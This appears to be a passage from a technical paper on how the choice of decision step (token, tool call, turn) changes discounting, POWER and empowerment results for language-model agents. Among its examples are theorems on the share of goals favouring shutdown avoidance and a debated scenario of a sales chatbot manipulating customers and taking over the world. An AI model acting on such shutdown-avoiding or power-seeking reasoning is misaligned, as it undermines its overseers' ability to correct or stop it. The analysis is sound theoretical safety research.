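Converting the discount rate also removes an apparent conflict in Proposition 5.5. With a rate of 0.99 per turn, the proposition allows POWER to differ by up to 0.01 between states one reversible step apart and by up to 0.20 between states 20 reversible turns apart. If we merge the 20 turns into one step, the converted rate is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, and the bound of 1 − γ becomes about 0.18. The limit of 0.01 would apply to the merged step only if we left the rate at 0.99.

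Some effects of short steps remain even with the right discount rate. Tallec and colleagues prove that as steps shrink, the value of taking any action and then following a policy approaches the value of following that policy from the start. A single action lasts too briefly to make much difference, so algorithms that learn by comparing the values of actions have trouble ranking the actions. The proof assumes that the state changes smoothly, as the position of a robot arm does. It doesn't cover an agent that can press a shutdown button, because that one brief action changes everything that follows.

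### Converting the rewards

Rewards received during an option also need to be discounted by base step. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 after a single base step, another gives 1.2 after 40 base steps, and no rewards follow either. In the framework of Sutton and colleagues, a reward on the next base step keeps its full value, so the quick option is worth 1. With γ = 0.99, the slow option is worth 1.2 × 0.99^39, or about 0.81. If a modeller treats each option as a single step and applies γ^40 only to rewards after the slow option, the reward of 1.2 is not discounted and the slow option looks better.

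De Asis and Sutton find a version of this problem in the standard definition of discounted reward, which gives the first reward full weight however long the agent waited for it. If all steps have the same length, this multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor and does not change their ranking. If the lengths vary, the definition favours slow actions. They propose discounting the first reward by the duration of its own step. They tested this on a simulated robot joint whose steps varied randomly around 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds. After tuning, a learning algorithm with the correction never did worse than the same algorithm without it, and sometimes did much better.

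Rewards that build up over time need a further adjustment. If a state gives a reward of 1 per step and we divide each step into 500, the agent collects 500 times as much reward unless we scale it down. Tallec and colleagues therefore multiply rewards by the length of the step. This adjustment matters when we divide only some of the steps. If we divide every step into 500, leaving it out multiplies all rewards by the same number, which does not change which policy is best.

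### Spending time to gain resources

Suppose the coding agent can collect a reward of 1 now, or use two tool calls to gain resources, such as access to a faster server, and then collect 3. With a discount factor of 0.99 per call, waiting is worth 3 × 0.99², or about 2.94, so the agent should invest. If the factor of 0.99 applies per token instead, and the two calls take 1,000 tokens, waiting is worth 3 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.0001, so the agent should take the reward of 1 now.

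The break-even delay is the number of steps n at which 0.99^n equals 1/3, which is about 109 regardless of how long a step is. If a step is one token, this delay is less than a quarter of a tool call. If a step is one tool call, the delay is longer than the whole job, and if a step is one subtask, it is about 1.1 million tokens.

Turner and colleagues' conjecture about amassing resources applies when γ is near 1, but how near it must be depends on the length of the step. In this example, the investment is worthwhile if γ is above 0.58 when each step is a call, or above 0.9989 when each step is a token.

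The same arithmetic affects how many reward functions favour staying active. Suppose the agent can accept shutdown, or spend two calls gaining access to a system and then settle permanently in any of nine finished states. Shutdown and the finished states have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent earns nothing while it works. The best of the nine rewards averages 9/10. If the work takes m steps, carrying on is better than shutdown for a share γ^m × 9/10 of reward functions, by the reasoning used earlier for the job with two methods. This share is 88% with a discount factor of 0.99 per call, but about 0.004% if the same factor applies per token.

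The reversal depends on assuming that the work gives no reward. If each working state also has a random reward between 0 and 1, the share is 1/2 + γ^m × 2/5. This is 89% with a discount factor of 0.99 per call and barely above 50% with 0.99 per token, so the case for staying active almost disappears but doesn't reverse.

### Steps of unequal length

So far, each decision at a given level has taken the same time. Suppose an option lasts either 1 base step or 99, with equal probability. At γ = 0.99, its expected discount factor is (0.99 + 0.99^99)/2, or about 0.68. An option that always takes 50 steps has the same average duration but a factor of only about 0.61. Each additional step removes less value than the one before, so finishing 49 steps early adds more value than finishing 49 steps late removes. The uncertain option is discounted as much as one that always takes about 38 steps.

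Economists call this preference risk-seeking over time. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes it as a well-known feature of standard discounting and cites an experiment in which only 2.9% of people were consistently risk-seeking over time. The agents in the power-seeking theorems discount exponentially, though people may not. Such an agent prefers a way of gaining access that might work at once or might take 99 attempts over a reliable one that takes 50. If a model counts each option as a single step, it discounts both by a factor of 0.99 and the difference disappears.

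No single discount rate per decision can match a rate per base step when decisions vary in length. In the coding run, 0.99 per call matches 0.99998 per token because every call takes 500 tokens. If one call took 50 tokens and another took 5,000, the same rate per token would give them discount factors of 0.999 and 0.904. A rate of 0.99 per call would undervalue whatever follows the short call and overvalue whatever follows the long one.

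Some designers nevertheless discount per decision because it makes learning easier. In *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) trained an agent to control six lifts serving 15 floors of a university building in Amsterdam. Their simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, but the agent decides only when somebody calls a lift. Two calls can fall within the same 0.1 seconds at busy times and be hours apart at night.

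The agent earned higher rewards and produced shorter waits when it was trained with discounting per decision than with discounting every 0.1 seconds. With discounting every 0.1 seconds, a long quiet period reduced the value of the next state to almost nothing, which made learning unstable. Quiet periods also brought few rewards, so in this building the reward between two decisions depended little on the time between them.

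The result supports discounting per decision when training systems in which little happens during long gaps. The two rates still aren't equivalent, because an agent that discounts per decision treats a quiet night and a fraction of a second as equally long delays.

### What a discount rate of 1 settles

When γ = 1, the conversion is unnecessary for total reward in a finite episode, provided that the rewards come from events such as passing a test. Each event counts once, and because 1^k is 1 for any k, it counts in full however many steps came before it.

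The rule for ending an episode can make the results depend on step length again. Suppose one option yields 1 unit of reward and takes 1 base step, while another yields 5 units and takes 10 base steps. If the episode ends after ten decisions, repeating the first option earns 10 units and repeating the second earns 50. If it ends after 100 base steps, repeating the first earns 100 units and repeating the second still earns 50.

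Average reward also depends on whether we count per decision or per base step, even if the episode never ends. The second option earns 5 units per decision and the first earns 1. Under Wan and colleagues' definition, which counts per base step, the second earns 0.5 and the first earns 1, so the ranking reverses. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) studies how agents learn to maximise average reward when each option takes a random amount of time.

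When an agent repeats an option forever, its average reward per base step is the option's expected reward divided by its expected duration. The spread of durations doesn't affect this average, although it does matter under discounting. An option that lasts 1 or 99 steps with equal probability is as good as one that always lasts 50 if they have the same expected reward.

Turner and colleagues' average-reward theorems still hold if every step becomes longer by the same factor, because all the averages then change by the same factor and keep their ranking. Only unequal steps can change the ranking, as they did for the maintenance routines in the previous section.

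These theorems also don't apply to every agent that ignores delay. For example, a coding agent might receive 1 unit of reward for a finished job and nothing afterwards. Its total reward depends on whether it finishes, but its average reward over an endless future is zero either way. Turner and colleagues avoid such ties by letting the final state keep giving reward, which suits an agent with lasting goals better than one whose episode ends.

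### Trained agents and shutdown

Training influences what an agent wants, so its goals are unlikely to be a random sample of all reward functions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine whether the argument about shutdown still works given this influence. They assume that the agent learns a reward function at random from the *training-compatible goal set*, the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, one agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far end, so its behaviour was compatible both with wanting the coin and with wanting to reach the end of the level.

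The agent then enters a new situation, where one action leads to shutdown. It can't reach any state it visited in training, and no state has a negative reward. Since the rewards of unvisited states had no effect on training, permuting them produces other reward functions in the same set.

The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward of a state to which the agent can keep returning. In this setting the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, while it can collect the other reward repeatedly. The swap works if the expected discounted number of visits to that state is greater than 1:

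V = E[sum over visits of γ^(t−1)] > 1, where t is the step on which each visit occurs

Under this condition, the swap turns any reward function that makes shutdown optimal into one that makes avoiding shutdown optimal. If n states meet the condition, then for every training-compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. Leaving out ties, the share that favour avoiding it is therefore at least n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one state and 9/10 for nine. A higher γ gives later visits more weight, so more states meet the condition and this minimum share rises.

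Krakovna and Kramar do not specify how long a step is, but we can apply their condition to the coding run. If the agent first reaches a state on step d and then stays there, V is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, V exceeds 1 when d is at most 459. Suppose the agent can settle in any of four states that are one subtask (20 calls) away and in any of five others that are 50 subtasks (1,000 calls) away.

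| Discount rate | Furthest qualifying state | Qualifying states | Guaranteed share that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per token | 459 tokens, less than one call | 0 | none |
| 0.99 per call | 459 calls | 4 | 4/5 |
| 0.99 per subtask | 459 subtasks, or 9,180 calls | 9 | 9/10 |
| 0.99998 per token, converted from 0.99 per call | about 538,000 tokens, or 1,076 calls | 9 | 9/10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the theorem guarantees nothing about this agent, because every place where it could settle is too far away. The share could still be large, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

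The last row is more surprising because its guarantee is stronger than in the row for calls, even though its discount rate is equivalent to 0.99 per call. The difference arises because shutdown is assumed to give a reward for only one step. In the token-level model that step lasts one token, while an agent that settles elsewhere collects a reward on every token. Shortening the step therefore makes shutdown less attractive even after we convert γ. If shutdown gave a reward for 500 tokens, the result would match the row for calls.

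In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps receiving reward after shutdown, so no state that it reaches after the first step can match shutdown's discounted number of visits. Under that model, Krakovna and Kramar's swap would no longer be guaranteed to work for any of the nine states, at any step length. The result therefore depends heavily on how the model treats shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also say that several of their other assumptions need further work, including the random choice of a goal and the complete separation between training states and new ones.

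### Looking ahead a fixed number of steps

A measure of power can ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps instead of discounting the future. One such measure is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that n-step empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the next n actions can transmit to the observation that follows them. If the environment is deterministic and the agent observes the full state, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps.

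Suppose an agent starts in either a lobby or a corridor. From the lobby, it can step into any of four closed rooms, where it must then stay. From the corridor, it can take either of two branches, each of which splits in two at the next step, and so on for five steps. After one step, the agent could be in any of four places from the lobby (2 bits) but only two from the corridor (1 bit), so the lobby is better at n = 1. After five steps, it could still be in only four places from the lobby (2 bits) but in 32 from the corridor (5 bits), so the corridor is better at n = 5.

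POWER has a similar reversal, but it depends on the discount rate γ instead of n. If rewards are uniform and the agent can stay at the end of the last branch, the lobby's POWER is 4/5 at every discount rate. The corridor's POWER is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and close to 32/33 when γ is near 1.

Salge and colleagues show how the number of steps, n, affects empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. With one-step empowerment, an agent in a tiny room whose walls are a step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. With five steps, scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares), and central squares tend to score higher. If n is large enough for the agent to reach every square from anywhere, all squares score the same.

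Turner and colleagues object that n is arbitrary and does not account for the agent's discount rate. They also give an example in which empowerment has one value for odd n and another for even n, so it does not converge as n grows.

In this theory, a longer horizon is mathematically the same as a longer decision step. Salge and colleagues treat a fixed sequence of n actions as one action with no inner structure. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes such sequences as single actions "at a higher level of decision making". A horizon of five steps covers 5 tokens if each step is a token, 2,500 if each is a call, and 50,000 if each is a subtask. To keep the horizon the same length in tokens when steps are k times longer, we have to divide n by k.

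This conversion is exact only if the longer steps include every sequence of the shorter ones and the agent can't adjust its actions along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far. It counts bits over the whole period, which avoids the problem that average reward had when steps differed in length.

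Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, replace the fixed horizon with a random one. At each step, the look-ahead ends with probability 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 it covers about 100 steps on average. They prove that in finite environments, an agent in a state with high empowerment has a guaranteed minimum ability to adapt to an unknown reward function, if the distribution of rewards favours no particular direction. Without that condition, the guarantee can fail completely. Their version brings empowerment closer to POWER but, like POWER, it requires converting γ whenever the length of a step changes.

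Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use the same kind of random horizon to measure how much influence an agent's actions actually have. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping website and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

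Song and colleagues counted typing the username and typing the password as separate actions. The difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. They suggest this is because the agent types the username first, and a valid username gives no access without the right password. If they had counted filling in the whole form as one action, they would have attributed the gain in influence to that action and would not have seen a difference between usernames and passwords.

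## Single tokens as the decision step

A token is the shortest decision step a language model can have, and researchers have a standard MDP for it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode is one complete output, which ends when the model produces an end-of-output token or reaches a maximum length. The transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from how the model picks its tokens.

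The reward usually arrives only when the output is complete, and γ is usually 1 because outputs are finite. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adopts both conventions, which avoids the discounting problems of very short steps within a single output. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training methods, calls this setup the token-level MDP, as opposed to a response-level MDP, in which the whole response is a single action.

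### A tree with no favoured branch

The state in this model retains every earlier token. If two outputs differ in even one token, they lead to different states, and no later tokens can lead them to the same state. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calls this property history-injectivity and contrasts text with a robot arm, which can reach the same position by different movements. Because each text has only one history, the graph of states is a tree that branches from the prompt.

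A simple case, with a fixed output length and no end token for now, shows how this affects POWER. The model has two tokens, a and b, and always writes three of them, so there are eight finished texts, each a terminal state. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, only the finished texts matter, and the formula n/(n + 1) gives the POWER of every state.

| Tokens written | States at this depth | Finished texts still reachable from each | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
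|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/2 |

POWER falls with every token, by an amount that doesn't depend on which token the model writes. This is also true at lower discount rates, because the parts of the tree below a and b have the same shape.

Proposition 6.9 therefore applies in both directions. Swapping every text that begins with *a* for the matching text that begins with *b* turns each set of texts into an exact copy of the other. For any reward function, as many of its permuted versions make *a* strictly better as make *b* strictly better. A particular reward function can still strongly favour one token, but no first token is better for most reward functions. The same argument holds for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and any fixed output length. If one token begins a sentence accepting shutdown and another begins a sentence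 refusing it, both have the same POWER in this model, because the model includes only the text and not what happens when somebody acts on it.

The balance is less exact when something else, such as a tool, adds to the text. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* points out that the states still form a tree if each state records what the environment did, but the branches may no longer match. Suppose the tool always gives the same reply after token *a*, but gives one of two equally likely replies after token *b*. After any reply, the model chooses between two final tokens. With γ close to 1, POWER is 2/3 after either *a* or *b*. Yet *a* is the better choice for 19/36 of reward functions, or about 53%, because after *b* the model gets the average of two uncertain results, which is less often very high. This small preference comes from the predictability of the replies and has nothing to do with gaining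 control.

### The unread blog and the sales chatbot

The tree result could reveal something about text or a fault in the measure. Alex Turner, first author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, debated a closely related question with the LessWrong commenter ofer. They did so in the comments on Turner's post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, titled *MDPs are not subjective* on his website.

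The post responds to an example from ofer about a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, each sequence of actions leads to its own state, so the graph becomes a tree, and ofer concludes that all states have equal POWER. (If the tree has a last level, this is exact only for states at the same depth, as in the table above.) The student's real prospects haven't changed, so POWER seems to depend on an arbitrary decision about what to include in the state. Turner answers that the decision isn't arbitrary, because how an agent is built determines what it observes and which actions it can take.

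In the comments, ofer gave an example closer to language models, in which a chatbot tries to sell something and an episode is one exchange with a customer. The state is all the text that the two have written. If this includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, POWER is the same whatever the chatbot writes. Turner agreed and saw no problem, since no kind of message would help with most goals. The customer's behaviour can't expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to write more text.

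ofer replied that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner's first answer was that this plan requires a world outside the conversation, which the text-only model leaves out. If the state included that world, and the chatbot could lose its influence over it, POWER would vary between states again. ofer then explained that the intended model did include the world: its states recorded the position of every atom on something like Earth, and the chatbot's messages appeared there by magic.

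Even with this clarification, the graph is the same regular tree as before if every sequence of messages still leads to a different arrangement of atoms and the chatbot can always send another message. The theorems depend only on the graph, so their conclusions are the same for both models. Turner considered this decisive. ofer pointed out that an optimal chatbot rewarded for payments would still take over the world if some message could cause that and nothing else earned as much. Turner didn't dispute that one reward function could have this effect, but used "instrumental convergence" for incentives that most reward functions share. ofer had in mind the goals that real AI systems are likely to have.

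### Adding an action log

ofer then generalised the unread blog to any environment. Add an *action log*, which records each action and affects nothing else. If the agent always has the same number of actions available, the graph becomes a regular tree and the tendency to seek power disappears. It seems absurd, ofer argued, that adding a record nobody uses could do this.

A small example makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, twice. The first press either accepts shutdown or carries on. If the agent carries on, the second press chooses between finished version A and finished version B. If it has accepted shutdown, the second press does nothing. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the better first press is the one that leads to the highest-reward end state. (The numbers apply the published definitions to an invented case.)

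| What the state records | End states after shutdown | End states after carrying on | Share of reward functions for which carrying on is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world only | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The world and a log of both presses | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| The world and a log that stops at shutdown | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The world and a log of eight presses made after shutdown | 256 | 2 | less than 1% |

Adding the full log removes the preference for carrying on, as ofer said. Turner accepted this but argued that the log also changes which goals we are counting. A reward function in the original model gives shutdown one reward, but with the log it can give "shutdown, then left button" a high reward and "shutdown, then right button" a low one. If we use the original reward functions in the larger model, so that rewards don't depend on the log, carrying on is again better for 2/3 of them. The tendency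 disappears only if we draw rewards separately for every combination of world and log. Turner calls such a distribution "unstructured" and expects the goals people give agents to have much more structure, and so still expects instrumental convergence in practice.

In reply, ofer argued that a log that makes up a tiny part of the environment shouldn't affect what is true of most objectives, whether we weight them equally or favour simple ones. This is mistaken for equal weighting. The last row of the table adds only one byte, but a byte has 256 possible values, so it turns one shutdown state into 256. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the log, however large the rest of the world is. Still, ofer's principle is attractive as a requirement for a sensible way of weighting goals, since few of us would expect a one-byte counter to make an agent favour shutdown.

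ofer's own proposal was to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, which would favour simple ones. Turner wasn't sure that this would help, because some simple reward functions do depend on the log. One could give a reward of 1 if the log begins with a chosen sequence and 0 otherwise. Without a log, Turner argued, it is much harder to specify a goal that requires an arbitrary sequence of actions, such as one that makes Pac-Man start by circling the level anticlockwise. ofer answered that only a very small share of all the reward functions that use the log are simple. An arbitrary yes-or-no reward for every sequence of 20 button presses, for instance, takes 2²⁰ bits to write down, or about a million.

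The size of the effect depends on how much weight the log-based goals receive. If they receive 10% of the weight and the other goals ignore the log, carrying on in the two-button example is better for 65% of goals by weight (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 2/3), instead of 67%. Neither Turner nor ofer estimated this weight, and the theorems don't determine it.

They also disagreed about whether real environments contain anything like an action log. ofer suggested a security camera whose recordings are part of the state. Turner objected that a camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, while the log in ofer's argument continues. The third row of the table supports this objection, because a log that stops at shutdown leaves the result at 2/3. ofer replied that a separate log isn't necessary if you can work out the agent's past actions from the present state of the world. This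 is possible in a deterministic world whose dynamics can be run backwards, except where different actions have the same effect. But ofer had already accepted that a regular tree can't represent an environment in which the agent loses all influence.

Turner's argument shows that the tendency returns in full if goals don't depend on the log. The argument by ofer shows that what the modeller puts in the state can determine the count, even when what the agent can do to the world stays the same. This matters particularly for token-level models, because the standard state is the text so far, which already contains a complete record of the model's actions. A conclusion about power-seeking at this level needs either a way for the text to stop or an assumption that goals don't depend on some of the differences between texts.

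### The end-of-output token

The standard model does let the text stop. With the tokens a and b, an end token, and an automatic end after three content tokens, there are 15 possible outputs: the empty one, two with one content token, four with two, and eight with three. If each output's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every output is equally likely to be the best, so stopping at once is best for 1/15 of reward functions.

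At the token level, the model first chooses among the end token, a and b. The end token leads to one output, while a and b lead to seven each. With γ close to 1 and uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 1/2 after the end token and 7/8 after a or b. Most reward functions favour continuing over ending, by 14 to 1, which looks like shutdown avoidance.

If the whole output is one action, the model chooses once from a list of 15. The empty output is still best for 1/15 of reward functions, as is every other output, such as *aba*. The 14-to-1 majority comes from grouping the other 14 outputs together as "not stopping". We could just as well group the outputs by whether they begin with *a*. Most reward functions (8/15) favour an output that doesn't, but nobody would call this a tendency to avoid the letter *a*. The token-level description makes the end token look special because it presents ending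 as a separate early choice.

An end token also differs from shutting down an agent. It usually passes the turn to a user or a tool, and the model then writes again.

In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the end token leads to a terminal state that gives no reward, so all outputs have the same average reward and can't be ranked by it. The counts here are based on the assumption that each output instead keeps giving its own reward after the end token.

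Two changes to the example show how much the 1/15 figure depends on the setup. First, suppose the model can keep writing after the end token until it has produced three tokens, like the chatbot that keeps sending messages to a closed window, and the state records this unread text. There are now 27 possible sequences, nine of which begin with the end token, so stopping at once is best for 1/3 of reward functions, even though the reader still sees the same 15 outputs.

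Alternatively, the 15 outputs can stay the same while a reward's value halves with each extra step before it arrives. Ending at once then brings the reward sooner, and with uniform rewards it is best for 65% of reward functions. Discounting can therefore turn the apparent shutdown avoidance into a preference for ending, although γ = 1/2 per token is a far steeper discount than researchers would normally use.

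If every possible output were equally likely to be the best, an optimal language model would almost always write until it reached its length limit. With 50,000 content tokens and a limit of 500 tokens, about 99.998% of possible outputs run to the limit, because each extra token multiplies the number of texts by 50,000. Real models regularly stop much earlier, because they learn from texts that end and from rewards for useful answers. Since counting outputs equally predicts even this simple behaviour badly, it is a poor basis for predicting whether an agent will resist shutdown.

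### Counting texts or counting effects

Many different texts can have the same effect. A command does the same thing if it contains extra spaces, lists its settings in a different order or includes a comment that the computer ignores. Suppose a coding agent can make one of two tool calls. It can write the first in 1,000 ways and the second in 10, and all the ways of writing the same call have exactly the same effect.

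If each text has its own independent reward, the best of the 1,010 texts belongs to the first call for 1,000/1,010 of reward functions, a ratio of 100 to 1 in its favor. If each effect has its own reward and the wording doesn't matter, each call is better for half of reward functions, even though the agent has the same abilities in both models.

Turner and colleagues define two actions as equivalent in a given state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. If the state describes the files on a computer, the 1,000 phrasings of the first call are equivalent actions. The extra phrasings add nothing to POWER, because a visit distribution lists the states the agent visits and not the actions that led there. Proposition 6.9 also allows for duplicates, because its condition on which actions lead to a region of the environment treats equivalent actions alike.

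No two tokens are equivalent, because each leads to a different text. The definition still works, but the state contains a difference that has no further effect on the world. Merging the phrasings therefore requires changing the state as well as the length of the step. A model that treats each complete call as one action but still records its exact wording would have the same 100-to-1 count.

This makes the count easy to manipulate. Suppose the call with 10 phrasings accepts shutdown, and a designer adds a box to it where the agent can type a reason. If the box allows a million different reasons, accepting shutdown becomes best for more than 99.9% of reward functions over texts. The box works like Thorstad's Dreamland and leads to the same dilemma. Either a comment box largely solves the problem of shutdown, or the permutations shouldn't all get equal weight.

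A reward function can also depend slightly on wording. Suppose the effect of each call has a random reward between 0 and 1, and each phrasing adds a random bonus between 0 and 0.1. The best of 1,000 bonuses averages about 0.0999, and the best of 10 averages about 0.0909. The call with 1,000 phrasings therefore has an average advantage of only 0.009, so it is better for about 50.9% of reward functions, compared with 99% when every text has an independent reward. The number of phrasings hardly matters if goals are mostly about effects.

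Training rewards vary in how much they depend on wording. In Yang and colleagues' survey, some depend on whether the final answer is correct or whether the code passes its tests, so many different texts get the same reward. Others check that the response has a required format, which makes part of the wording matter. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the complete response, so wording anywhere in it can affect the score. A model trained on any of these rewards may still learn goals that depend on other things.

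There is some direct evidence that treating different texts as the same state can be useful. Chen and colleagues tried to predict, from a partly written answer, the final reward a language model would earn. One of their methods, Numca, groups partial solutions to mathematics problems by the numbers that appear in them and ignores the rest of the text. Its average error was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for a baseline that gave every partial answer to a problem the same average score. If the values of different texts were unrelated, grouping them wouldn't help.

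On science questions, where numbers are rarely useful milestones, Numca lost its advantage, with an error of 0.217 against 0.215 for the simple average. The predictions concern the model's existing behaviour, while POWER measures the best possible behaviour. They still illustrate a practical difficulty with counting effects instead of texts, because somebody has to know which differences between texts can be ignored.

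## Tool calls and turns as the decision step

An agent's environment responds only when the agent finishes its output, such as a complete tool call, and not after each token. This makes the turn a natural decision step. While a coding agent is still writing a command, for example, no files change and no tests run.

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define a turn-level MDP in which the state at the start of a turn is everything exchanged so far, including the latest tool result, and the action is the agent's entire response. They argue that this model is more uniform than a token-level one, where most steps add one token to the state but the step between two turns adds a whole block of tool output. In their view, this mixture makes future rewards harder to predict.

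Turns still vary widely in size. One may be a single short command, while another contains pages of reasoning followed by a script that runs twenty commands. The environment responds once to each, so both count as one step in a turn-level model.

### Discounting inside a tool call

If the reward depends on the complete call, somebody who trains the agent token by token has to decide what each token is worth. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, showed that a common way of doing this changes which behaviour is optimal. They use two discount rates, γ_a between one action and the next and γ_w between tokens of the same action, where an action is one complete output. If an action has n tokens and earns reward R, the value of choosing its j-th token is

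γ_w^(n−j) × (R + γ_a × value of the best continuation)

If γ_w is 1, every token in the best action has that action's full value, and the token-level optimum matches the action-level one. If γ_w is lower, the two differ, and the gap grows with the length of the action. At γ_w = 0.95, the first token has 81% of the action's value in a 5-token action and about 0.15% in a 128-token action.

Discounting per token can make an agent prefer short outputs to useful ones. Suppose a 5-token command earns a reward of 1, a 50-token command earns 2, and no rewards follow either. At the first token, the short command is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and the long one is worth 2 × 0.95⁴⁹, or about 0.16. An agent that discounts per action would choose the long command. If all actions have the same length, discounting per token doesn't change the ranking of immediate rewards, but the agent discounts later rewards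 more heavily. With ten tokens per action and a discount factor of 0.95, each action reduces the value of all later rewards by 40%, compared with 5% if the same factor is applied per action.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose discounting only when an action ends. If all calls have the same length, this leads to the same choices between calls as the γ^k conversion. If lengths vary, it treats a long command as no slower than a short one, which suits an agent whose commands take far longer to run than to write.

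Wen and colleagues compared three ways of training the language model LLaMA2-7B. One optimised whole actions, another discounted every token by the same factor as every action, and their own method, POAD, set γ_w, the discount between tokens within an action, to 1. In two of the test environments, a simulated kitchen and a simulated household, the agent chose from about ten actions of 5 to 10 tokens each. POAD learned faster than whole-action training and its final performance was at least as good, while the version that discounted every token did worse.

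In a third environment, a related model wrote data-science code in actions of up to 128 tokens. Working code scored between 0 and 1, and code that failed to run scored −1. Whole-action training was impractical here because it needed a short list of permitted actions. The gap between the two token-level methods was larger than in the kitchen and household environments, as the formula predicts for longer actions.

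The researchers also varied the discount rates on a household task, heating a pancake. With γ_a fixed at 0.95, they tried γ_w at 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and performance fell further behind POAD as γ_w decreased. Setting γ_a to 1 made both POAD and whole-action training worse. This may be partly because the task gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before, so an agent that ignores delay between actions has no reason to finish quickly.

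The trained agents then attempted six related tasks, such as heating a pizza or doing laundry. POAD had the highest average return in five of them. On laundry it scored 0.70, against 0.60 for whole-action training and 0.57 for discounting every token. All three methods completed every task within the 50-step limit, so the differences in return reflect how quickly they finished.

Several of the same researchers also keep the discount factor at 1 within actions in a related method. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains why training by token is attractive despite these complications. With a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, there are 32,016²⁵⁶ possible outputs of 256 tokens, but an agent that chooses one token at a time compares only 32,016 possibilities at each position.

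### Training by token and by turn

To learn from a run, an agent needs an estimate of which actions helped. The usual measure is an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it does than the agent's average behaviour in the same state. Two common training methods estimate this differently.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. It then gives every token in a response the same credit (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict future reward from a partly completed run. An action gets credit if the critic's prediction rises after it.

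Engineers usually apply PPO to tokens, but Li and colleagues apply it to turns. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, and the whole response shares the resulting credit. They tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and can get permanently stuck.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
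| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The numbers are average rewards, and "crashed" means training collapsed. The turn-level version did best in every row, though the difference was small on WebShop.

*SeeUPO* also uses turns as the decision step but needs no critic. During training, it treats each turn as a separate agent, and all the agents share the final reward. It updates the turns from last to first (backward induction), so each update accounts for later turns that have already improved. The paper proves that this order leads to the best overall policy in its model of a multi-turn task.

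On two tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL v4, *SeeUPO* raised the average score of Qwen3-14B to 60.8%, compared with 42.4% for GRPO and 39.4% for PPO. *SeeUPO* also notes that the separate agents exist only during training and don't reflect how the finished system works. The decision step used in training is therefore weak evidence about how the trained agent makes decisions.

### One objective at two levels

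*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* combines the token and turn levels. It proves that every policy earns the same expected reward in both models if the token-level model loses no information from the turn-level one, both use the same rewards and the same rule for ending a run, and γ = 1.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of a complete turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the one that ends the turn. Every complete run therefore has the same probability whether we multiply token by token or turn by turn. Its reward is also the same, so the average reward is the same in both cases.

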